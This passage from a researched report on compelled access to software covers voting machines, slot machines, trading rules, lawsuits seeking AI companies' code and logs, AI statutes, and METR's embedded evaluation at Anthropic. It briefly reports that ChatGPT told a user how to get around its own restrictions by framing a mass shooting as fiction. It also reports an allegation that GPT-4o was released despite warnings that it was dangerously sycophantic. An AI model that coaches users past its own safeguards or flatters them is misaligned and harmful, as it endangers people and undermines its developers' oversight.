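On 3 August Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems and immediately restored it with conditions. She limited Diebold and Sequoia to one machine each per polling place and required tighter security and audits after each election, SC Media reported. Hart faced no limit on the number of machines and had less stringent audits. Most Californians would have to vote on paper in the February primary.

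The vendors had accused the red teams of ignoring the precautions taken around the machines, and Bowen's conditions largely made some of those precautions compulsory. The most useful condition was a manual count of ballots after the election, which can expose a wrong total without anyone having to trust the software.

ES&S lost its approval for Los Angeles County because it missed the deadline. Reviewers then examined its code and tested the system by attacking it. The state published both reports that October, and Bowen approved the system with conditions in January 2008. Cybergenetics kept its code from defendants in many courts and still sold TrueAllele, but a voting-machine company that withheld its code from reviewers in California could have lost its customers there.

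The findings also affected equipment that the reviewers had not examined. In December 2007 Bowen imposed new conditions on ES&S's optical scanners, based partly on the review of Diebold's code. She could do this because the scanners' original 2005 approval reserved the right to add requirements later (California Secretary of State, 2007).

Rubin had hoped the machines would disappear, but that took much longer. Bowen's office revised the conditions on Diebold's system in October 2007 and again in December 2009. In August 2019, a later California Secretary of State, Alex Padilla, finally withdrew approval from every system made by Premier, the new name for Diebold's voting business. For twelve years, counties could legally use a system whose reviewers had concluded that its own controls could not guarantee a trustworthy election.

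### North Carolina's escrow law

North Carolina had made access to code a standing requirement two years earlier, after losing more than 4,000 votes in an election. Its 2005 law required voting-machine vendors to name their programmers and place their source code in escrow with a third party. The state elections board and the chairs of the state's political parties could then have the code reviewed for security weaknesses, according to EFF. Including the parties was sensible because each has a strong motive to find a flaw that might help its opponents.

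The law covered all code relevant to how the system worked, including code the vendor had bought from others. Diebold sued the elections board on 4 November 2005, saying it could not supply the source code of the third-party applications in its machines. It obtained a temporary order protecting it from civil and criminal liability. EFF joined the case to defend the law. On 30 November Judge Narley Cashwell dismissed the suit. In remarks reproduced by VotersUnite, he insisted on "the literal language" of the statute.

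The next day the elections board certified Diebold anyway (Carlson (2005), in *North Carolina Certifies Voting Machine Vendors*). EFF went back to court, arguing that the board should have reviewed all the code first. The board replied that third-party software was exempt, and the court denied EFF's motion. But the escrow deadline of 22 December still applied, and Diebold withdrew from the state that day and offered to help rewrite the law. This left only one approved vendor, ES&S, and raised doubts about whether counties could buy new equipment in time (Robertson (2005), in *Diebold withdraws as N.C. voting equipment vendor; only one left*).

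It is unclear whether Diebold was unable or unwilling to comply. ES&S said that it regularly met escrow requirements elsewhere. Diebold's spokesman told Computerwoche that, by the state's own assessment, none of the vendors could meet North Carolina's. These statements may both be true if other states asked for less. North Carolina might have kept more vendors by demanding only the code each company had written, plus the exact name and version of every component it had bought. But the code in the purchased components would then have gone unread, and an attacker can exploit a flaw there as easily as in the vendor's own code.

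### Slot machines in Nevada

Nevada inspects gambling software routinely. A licensed manufacturer has to get approval before a casino can offer a new slot machine to the public, except during an authorised trial. The process appears in the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) and the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026):

1. An independent laboratory registered with the state reviews the source code, tests the machine and certifies, under penalty of perjury, that it meets Nevada's rules.
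2. The manufacturer sends the Gaming Control Board a full description of the machine and its "control programs", the software that determines whether a player wins. It also supplies the mathematics behind the payouts, which must in theory return at least 75 percent of the money wagered.
3. The board's staff check the submission. They can demand two working machines and take them apart.
4. The board may order a trial in a casino, normally for up to 180 days.
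5. The board's laboratory writes an explanation of how the machine works. The manufacturer has fifteen business days to correct it or confirm it, again under penalty of perjury.
6. The board's chair usually makes the final decision.

The manufacturer pays the board $200 an hour to review a new machine and deposits at least $13,000 in advance. In New Jersey, by contrast, Colleen Cunningham had to abandon her challenge to a breath-test machine because nobody would pay for her experts.

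The laboratory is a private company that depends on manufacturers for business, so it has a reason to be lenient. Nevada tries to counter that incentive. The laboratory may not hold a financial interest in a manufacturer or help design a product, and it must report any attempt to influence it improperly. It also needs the board's approval for its test methods, and the board can enter its premises at any time.

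### Checking that the approved program is the one running

An inspection is of little use if the machine runs different software from the version inspected. When Adams read STRmix's code, he could not tell whether it was the version in use. Nevada's rules address this problem in several steps.

A machine runs a program built from source code rather than the source code itself, so the laboratory has to attest that the source code it reviewed produces software "materially identical" to the software it tested. This prevents a manufacturer from showing inspectors clean code and shipping a program built from something else.

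The laboratory then records a hash of each relevant file as it will appear on the installed machine. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. If someone changes even one character of the file, its hash will almost certainly change. Anyone with the laboratory's record can later calculate the hash of the installed file and check whether the two hashes match, without reading any code.

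Under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026), a slot machine must also verify its own software whenever it starts up, resets or has its door opened, and it must not run an invalid control program. Where a central server supplies the games, the server must check its own programs at least once every 24 hours and keep the results for 90 days. The machine and the server must both be able to run a check on demand.

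A rigged machine might report the fingerprint the inspector expected. The standards make this harder by requiring a second kind of hash, which mixes a key into the calculation. If the inspector chooses a new key each time, the machine cannot repeat a stored answer. It could still calculate the right answer from a hidden copy of the approved files, so the standards also require it to search its rewritable storage for unapproved programs. The machine runs this search too, so the system depends on protecting the checking software from alteration.

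A matching hash proves only that the program has not changed since the inspection. If the laboratory missed a flaw, every approved machine will have it, and the hashes will still match.

Manufacturers also need approval for later changes to control programs, though Nevada has relaxed this requirement to save time. In an emergency, the chair can orally approve a change to stop cheating or a malfunction. Some new machines can operate in casinos for up to 270 days before a laboratory certifies them, if players are told that the machines are on trial. Manufacturers of online gambling systems can install certain minor updates as soon as they notify the board, and then have 180 days to submit the full paperwork and the laboratory's certificate.

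If a machine does not work as its manufacturer certified, the chair can revoke its approval. The board can then order casinos to remove it. A casino that offers an unapproved machine faces disciplinary action under Nevada Revised Statutes 463.305.

Players see almost none of this, because laboratories must keep everything they learn confidential. Players therefore have to rely on the regulator, whereas California's voters could read the reviewers' findings. Nevada's task is also unusually well defined, because an inspector can calculate a slot machine's payout percentage and compare it with a legal minimum.

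### Regulation AT

In December 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures and other derivatives markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. The commission wanted access to trading firms' code but did not propose to approve it in advance. It assumed that automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading, since a faulty program can flood an exchange with orders.

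The Reg AT proposal would have required limits on orders at the trading firm, at the broker that handles its trades and at the exchange. Some firms that traded only their own money would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time. Firms would have had to keep a repository of their trading code, which CFTC staff could inspect without a subpoena, according to Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*.

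A subpoena is a formal demand that the recipient can ask a court to narrow or cancel before handing anything over. Without one, a firm would have to hand over its code before it could contest the demand. Brian Quintenz, one of the commissioners, called this a "likely unconstitutional" overreach in remarks quoted by FIA, the futures industry's trade body.

Trading firms also had more to lose from a leak than most of the vendors in earlier cases. A rival who learned a trading strategy could use it or trade against it the same day, while one who stole a slot machine's code would still need a licence to sell a copy in Nevada. The trading firm might never find out why its strategy had stopped making money. A collection of such code from competing firms would be an obvious target for thieves, so the case for access depended on how well the CFTC could protect the code.

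The CFTC received 54 comment letters on the first version. It held a public meeting in June 2016 and received 19 more letters, all expressing concern. That November it offered a compromise that reduced the three levels of control to two and changed the rules on registration, reporting and source code. It also gave firms that used other companies' trading software more ways to comply. But the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) describes both versions as compelling firms to produce code without a subpoena. The compromise therefore did not resolve the main objection, and the proposal made no further progress for more than three years.

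On 25 June 2020 the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw it. They also said that they would not pursue any other plan to compel firms to divulge source code without a subpoena. The same day they voted four to one to propose three principles that apply to exchanges instead of trading firms (Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT*). An exchange would have to:

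- have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions caused by electronic trading
- apply risk controls to every electronic order
- tell the CFTC about any significant disruption and what it did in response.

Heath Tarbert, the chairman, argued that exchanges understood these risks better than the regulator and needed freedom to adapt. Regulation AT would have locked in a list of controls drawn up in 2015, and trading volumes had since grown by more than half. This is a good argument against prescribing particular controls but a weaker one against letting the regulator read code, because a regulator that knows less than the firms it oversees has more need to see how their systems work.

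Rostin Behnam, who voted against both measures, questioned what the principles would change. Quintenz supported them but gave some reason to share Behnam's doubt, saying that he believed every exchange already had such controls and that the proposal merely codified existing practice. The principles also gave the CFTC no new way to see the program behind a disruption, so it would still need a subpoena.

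## Lawsuits seeking AI companies' code, logs and data

Private plaintiffs can sometimes get code that the CFTC could not. In a US federal lawsuit, either side can demand material relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, unless it is privileged. To judge proportionality, a court considers what is at stake, who already has the information, and whether the likely benefit outweighs the burden. Competitors, shoppers, publishers and bereaved families have sought evidence from AI companies through discovery.

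### OpenAI's source code in X Corp. v. Apple

In June 2024 Apple and OpenAI announced that Apple would build ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system. Elon Musk's companies X Corp. and xAI, which makes the rival chatbot Grok, sued them both, alleging that the arrangement was exclusive and unlawfully shut out competitors. The plaintiffs also asked for OpenAI's source code. According to the technology site 9to5Mac, OpenAI had argued, in essence, that technical obstacles made it impossible to integrate Grok, and the plaintiffs wanted the code to disprove this.

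Hal Ray, a federal magistrate judge in Fort Worth, refused the request on 22 January 2026 on two grounds (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Order*, 2026). The first was relevance. The lawsuit was about whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok and conspired to create a monopoly, and Ray did not see how OpenAI's code would help answer that.

The second ground is proportionality. Ray wrote that even if the code were relevant, a party seeking such sensitive material would first have to show that it had tried to get the information in other ways. X and xAI had not done so. OpenAI said it had already given them technical documents describing the interfaces that connect its software to other programs, and they still had time to gather more evidence about whether Apple could have integrated Grok.

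OpenAI had also offered a choice of two stipulations, or binding agreements about the case. The first would have barred both sides from using proprietary source code as evidence, and the second from arguing that integration was technically infeasible for reasons related to the code. The plaintiffs rejected both, although the second would have given them much of what they said they needed the code to prove. Ray wrote that they were giving "their competitor OpenAI" a choice between handing over its most sensitive information and admitting that Grok could have been integrated.

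Ray was clearly wary of the plaintiffs because they were competitors, but he did not treat this as a separate ground for his decision. His requirement to try other sources first applies to "any party's sensitive, confidential information", so it could equally hinder a plaintiff with no product to sell. It is also stricter than the four factors in *State v. Pickett*, which do not expressly require a defendant to exhaust other sources. Ray did not discuss whether an outside expert could inspect the code under a protective order, the solution the court chose in Centurion's dispute over teaching machines.

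Competitors can still obtain documents from OpenAI. Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to give Apple some documents on a faster timetable. Apple had accused OpenAI of using former Apple employees to obtain secret information, and the judge found Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken".

The Texas plaintiffs made one request that might have produced records about AI safety. At the hearing, they asked OpenAI to search the files of Jan Leike, who had co-led its research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Ray gave OpenAI a week to object and left the question open. Any search would have used search terms the parties had agreed on for a competition case, so it might have found little about safety.

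### Amazon's Just Walk Out software

Less than two months later, a federal court in Illinois ordered Amazon to produce source code in a case where the main dispute was what the code did. Amazon's Just Walk Out software tracks what each shopper takes from a shop and charges them for it, so they can leave without stopping at a till. A lawsuit filed in September 2023 alleges that Amazon collected shoppers' biometric information without the informed consent that Illinois law requires.

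Amazon denied that the software collected biometric identifiers, relying on a declaration by one of its engineers, Tian Lan, that the software used the location of a shopper's hand to track products and did not identify people by hand shape. The plaintiffs pointed to other parts of Lan's evidence suggesting that the software used geometric features that might count as biometric under the law. Biometric Update's *Amazon ordered to share ‘limited source code’ in biometric data privacy dispute* reports that the court did not make the plaintiffs accept Amazon's definition of a disputed term. The court found their request for limited source code proportional and set a deadline of 31 March.

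The court also rejected a trade secrecy objection, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Must Provide ‘Just Walk Out’ Source Code in Privacy Suit* (2026). But in May, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes refused to extend the order to the "development branch", a copy of the code in which programmers prepare changes. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Won’t Have to Turn Over All of Its ‘Just Walk Out’* (2026) reports that he thought this code might be relevant but that producing it would be disproportionate. This limit is sensible if the plaintiffs want to know what the software did to customers, because the version running in the shops is better evidence than unfinished work.

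OpenAI could offer to drop the argument that made its code useful to X and xAI, but Amazon would have conceded much of its defence by doing the same. Amazon was also asking the plaintiffs to trust an employee's description of a program they could not read. That was risky because such descriptions can be wrong, as Draeger's account of its own machine turned out to be in New Jersey's breath-test case.

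Discovery is less effective when another company holds the code abroad. In a separate biometric lawsuit against Amazon, a US court asked the Ontario courts to make ModiFace, a Canadian augmented-reality company, produce source code in readable form. The Ontario court refused, calling the request overly broad, unnecessary and contrary to Canadian public policy (Dino, 2024, *Ontario court limits enforcement of disclosure request in US privacy lawsuit*).

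### Training data and chat logs in the copyright cases

Authors and publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement have mostly sought data showing which works OpenAI used to train its models and how often ChatGPT reproduces them.

In a California case, authors asked for all of "English Colang", a dataset OpenAI used to train GPT-4. OpenAI had already produced two other datasets that allegedly contained pirated books. It offered only the English Colang documents that were at least 20,000 words long. That would probably have covered most novels but left out short stories and articles, and the authors said it would not let them find every infringement. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that the court ordered OpenAI to produce the training data.

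The largest dispute arose in New York over chat logs, the records of users' conversations with ChatGPT. The New York Times and other publishers first asked for 1.4 billion logs, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, but then wanted to do the searching itself and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work.

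Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the entire sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that OpenAI had not explained why the protective order was not enough to protect users' privacy. Wang refused to reconsider in December, finding that OpenAI had raised no new facts (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)).

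Wang thought that even conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles could matter, because OpenAI was defending its use of those articles as "fair use", an exception to copyright. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that she considered sufficient:

- a sample of 20 million logs instead of the tens of billions that OpenAI held
- the removal of identifying details
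- the protective order already in force in the case.

OpenAI asked District Judge Sidney Stein to overturn her orders, but he upheld them on 5 January 2026, as National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Like the appeals courts in disputes over trade secrets, he was deciding only whether the first judge had made a serious mistake.

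The publishers had good reason to want the whole sample. Suppose ChatGPT copies a news article in one of every 100,000 conversations. A random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 such conversations, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14 percent. If OpenAI handed over only the conversations its own search found, the publishers could not tell how many cases the search had missed.

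Even the full sample leaves out deleted chats, temporary chats and those of business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, so it could be misleading if people use ChatGPT differently in those chats. Anderson Kill also questions how thoroughly OpenAI removed personal information. A conversation about someone's illness or divorce can identify them without including their name, so users' privacy still depends on the lawyers and experts obeying the protective order.

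In March 2026 Wang went further, in an order quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). She told OpenAI to produce two "reservoirs" of 78 million and 10 million logs once it had agreed with the plaintiffs on how to protect users' privacy. She also ordered production of a journal kept by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, which had come to light in Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the chief executive.

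The same order dealt with Vinnie Monaco, whom OpenAI had chosen to answer the plaintiffs' questions on its behalf. A company has to prepare such a witness to share what the company knows as well as what the witness knows personally. Wang found that Monaco was not properly prepared, and that his answers and a pattern of objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning.

### Safety records in the chatbot harm suits

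People who blame a chatbot for a death or injury have a more direct reason to ask about its safeguards. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes their claim that the company could "identify and stop dangerous conversations" and send messages to human reviewers. The conversations alone cannot prove that claim, so the parents would also need to know what OpenAI's monitoring detected, how the company had set it to respond, and whether anyone reviewed the warnings.

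No court appears to have ordered a chatbot developer to hand over its internal safety tests, filter settings or records of decisions to relax safeguards. Wang's orders to produce chat logs probably come closest. They cover what ChatGPT told its users, but not how OpenAI tested or set its safeguards.

In February 2026 a California judge, Stephen Murphy, agreed that twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', should go forward together. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) contains his order and the supporting arguments, in which the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had designed and distributed ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and guardrails, and said they expected to examine terabytes of data and question many of its staff.

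OpenAI supported combining the cases, while the Raines and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. Murphy paused all of them until a single judge could take over. During the pause, the two sides still had to discuss unresolved discovery questions, but neither could ask a judge to compel disclosure. The state's Judicial Council later assigned the cases to San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*.

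The plaintiffs will probably seek records from before the release of GPT-4o, the model at issue in these cases. AI Productivity describes an allegation that OpenAI released the model despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning too ready to agree with users and affirm their feelings. Documents containing such warnings could show what the company knew, which the source code and the finished model would not.

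The plaintiffs may have seen company documents even without a court order requiring disclosure, because companies often hand them over without one. A protective order can keep those documents from the public. Cases can also end before a judge has to rule on access. Character.AI, another chatbot company, agreed in January 2026 to settle similar lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss a case over a shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

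A court can also require a safeguard, such as suspending a user's account, without examining how the company detects dangerous users. In April 2026 a woman asked for an emergency order against OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her while it reinforced his delusions. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application* (2026) also sought faster access to evidence. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing in May.

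A social media case is a closer model for obtaining safety records. Plaintiffs who accused TikTok of harming vulnerable users wanted internal documents about one user, Cooney. TikTok said it had already produced hundreds that mentioned her. Law Commentary's *Judge Orders TikTok to Produce Internal Records in Social Media Addiction Lawsuit* reports that Judge Kang ordered the company to search the records of staff responsible for user safety, complaints and media inquiries, but only for communications about Cooney's livestream and office visit in May 2025. He denied broader requests. Plaintiffs suing chatbot companies might likewise find it easier to get records of how safety staff handled one user's conversations than records of how the whole monitoring system was designed.

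### The Tumbler Ridge chat logs

The most revealing order so far concerns conversations that the parties had already put before the court. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she had opened another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town because the company had not alerted the police to the banned account.

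British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). She was announcing the province's lawsuit against the company in California, where survivors and victims' families are also suing.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to seal the logs as a whole. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not shown specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access, and that the media had already published many of the exchanges. The company had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed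 it. OpenAI also failed to show that a US law protecting electronic communications applied to ChatGPT.

Corley ordered the release of most of the logs on 8 December. At the plaintiffs' request, conversations giving practical advice on explosives or other weapons will stay out of the release while the parties propose how to seal them. Publishing such advice could help another attacker. The plaintiffs also wanted to remove possible sexual content involving a minor, but Corley refused because ChatGPT's replies to a user who said she was a minor were central to the case.

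In the Raine case, too, the company sought more secrecy for the conversations than the people suing it did. OpenAI filed the chat transcripts under seal, but the family chose to keep only part of them sealed, as OpenAI (2025) acknowledged.

Chat logs can show whether a safeguard failed in a particular conversation. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to get around its own restrictions by presenting a mass shooting as fictional. The full exchange would let outsiders check that report and see how the model responded when she tried it. It would not show how she opened a second account or why OpenAI did not call the police about the first.

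British Columbia's privacy commissioner is seeking further documents from OpenAI through an investigation that does not depend on the province winning its lawsuit. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the commissioner's order to produce them (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

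## Access to frontier AI developers under statutes and evaluator agreements

Provincial law lets British Columbia's privacy commissioner demand documents from OpenAI. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws aimed specifically at companies that build the most capable AI models. Two of those companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have also let outside evaluators into their offices under private agreements. Unlike officials acting under these laws, the evaluators need the company's consent.

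### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. Developers must keep records of how they trained and tested each model. If a model poses "systemic risk", they must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

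The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, for example after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out these evaluations. It may ask for access through an API, which lets other software use the model, or through other technical means, "including source code".

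Evaluators would learn little about a model from its source code alone, because its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Article 92 does not mention weights. The Commission could argue that the article's broad phrase about other technical means covers them, but a developer could dispute that. The AI Office can also open a "structured dialogue" about a company's internal tests and safeguards before it asks for access to the model, and this could be more useful than the code for understanding safety mechanisms.

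A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice. The CFTC sought the power to read trading firms' code under Regulation AT but never obtained it.

Article 78 requires the Commission, its experts and everyone else who applies the act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, expressly including source code. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must protect it against cyberattacks and must delete it once they no longer need it. A developer therefore cannot refuse a request just because the material is secret, but the public has no right to see what the AI Office saw. An individual who wants to find out about a decision cannot trigger these powers and has only the act's separate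 right to explanation in Article 86.

Article 78 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 requires the Commission to announce a request, so outsiders may not learn of one unless the Commission or the company discloses it.

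The act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives outside evaluators more access. Developers can choose to sign it to help show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories to that chapter promise to have independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. After release, they must give some evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards.

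The developers also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings and follow certain rules, and not to delay publication by more than thirty business days except in unusual circumstances. That limit is firmer than those in most private agreements, but the developer still chooses the evaluators.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model,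 they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers normally send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within fifteen days, and must alert an appropriate authority within twenty-four hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so a journalist cannot request them the way ProPublica requested New York's DNA software.

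California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the full version for five years. The law does not appoint anyone to compare the two versions. The state's attorney general could presumably demand the original during an investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation. An employee might provide that reason, since the law protects certain staff who report catastrophic risks or violations. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with revenue in the billions.

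New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have let the attorney general and state security officials read a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to SB 53. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A permanent office that already works alongside bank examiners is a better candidate for checking redactions than an emergency-services agency, if it uses its powers for that purpose.

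### xAI's trade-secret challenge and federal preemption

Another California law, AB 2013, has led to the clearest constitutional test of compulsory disclosure by AI companies. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including where the datasets came from and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. Unlike SB 53, it has no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued the state at the end of December 2025, days before the law took effect. The company argued that the law would destroy the value of its trade secrets, which amounted to taking its property without paying for it, and that the law unconstitutionally compelled it to speak.

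The property argument has some support in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), where the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution can protect trade secrets as property. Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had a claim over data it gave the government while federal law promised confidentiality, but not over data it submitted knowing that the government might disclose it. A developer that releases a model today has a weaker claim because it knows about AB 2013, though it could reply that it assembled much of its data before the law existed.

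In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had described its secrets too generally to show that the required summary would reveal any of them. Because he was ruling only on a preliminary injunction, he did not settle the constitutional question. SB 53 is less open to the same challenge because developers can redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but the redactions also make those documents harder to check.

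The federal government has tried to displace state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state regulation of AI from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override burdensome ones. Only Congress or a court, not an executive order, can stop California from enforcing SB 53. A federal law that blocked SB 53 without creating federal inspectors would leave oversight in the United States largely to private agreements.

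### METR inside Anthropic

Those agreements predate the recent announcements. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, ran a pilot with four developers in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public version.

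In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and committed his company to doing so. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would show the evidence to outsiders, who would publish their conclusions.

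Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

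These terms are much better than the ones Cybergenetics offered Corey Pickett's expert, who would have had to take notes by hand under supervision. They also let METR investigate questions it had not thought of before it arrived.

### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

METR published its first results from this kind of access on 5 November. It had tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because a company whose models help build their successors could improve them faster than its safety work can keep up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use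 of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. It mainly relied on an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

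The access was most useful where METR could compare a public document with a private one. Anthropic's public risk report of August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version, which METR also read, was less certain. Its best estimate was slightly under two, which Anthropic suspected was too high, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but it would have given readers a more reassuring picture than the company's own analysts had. SB 53 does not provide for anyone to make this comparison.

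In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. It opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

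The notice also shows that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from the assessment, which is much broader than the redaction categories it had announced three weeks earlier. The assessment had begun in August, so it may have followed older terms. If it did, later reports should contain more evidence; otherwise, the announced limit on redactions is weaker than it appears.

Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the full report, including the missing material. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity, and accepted that withholding the material made it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material but did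 not prevent the company from showing it privately to a committee.

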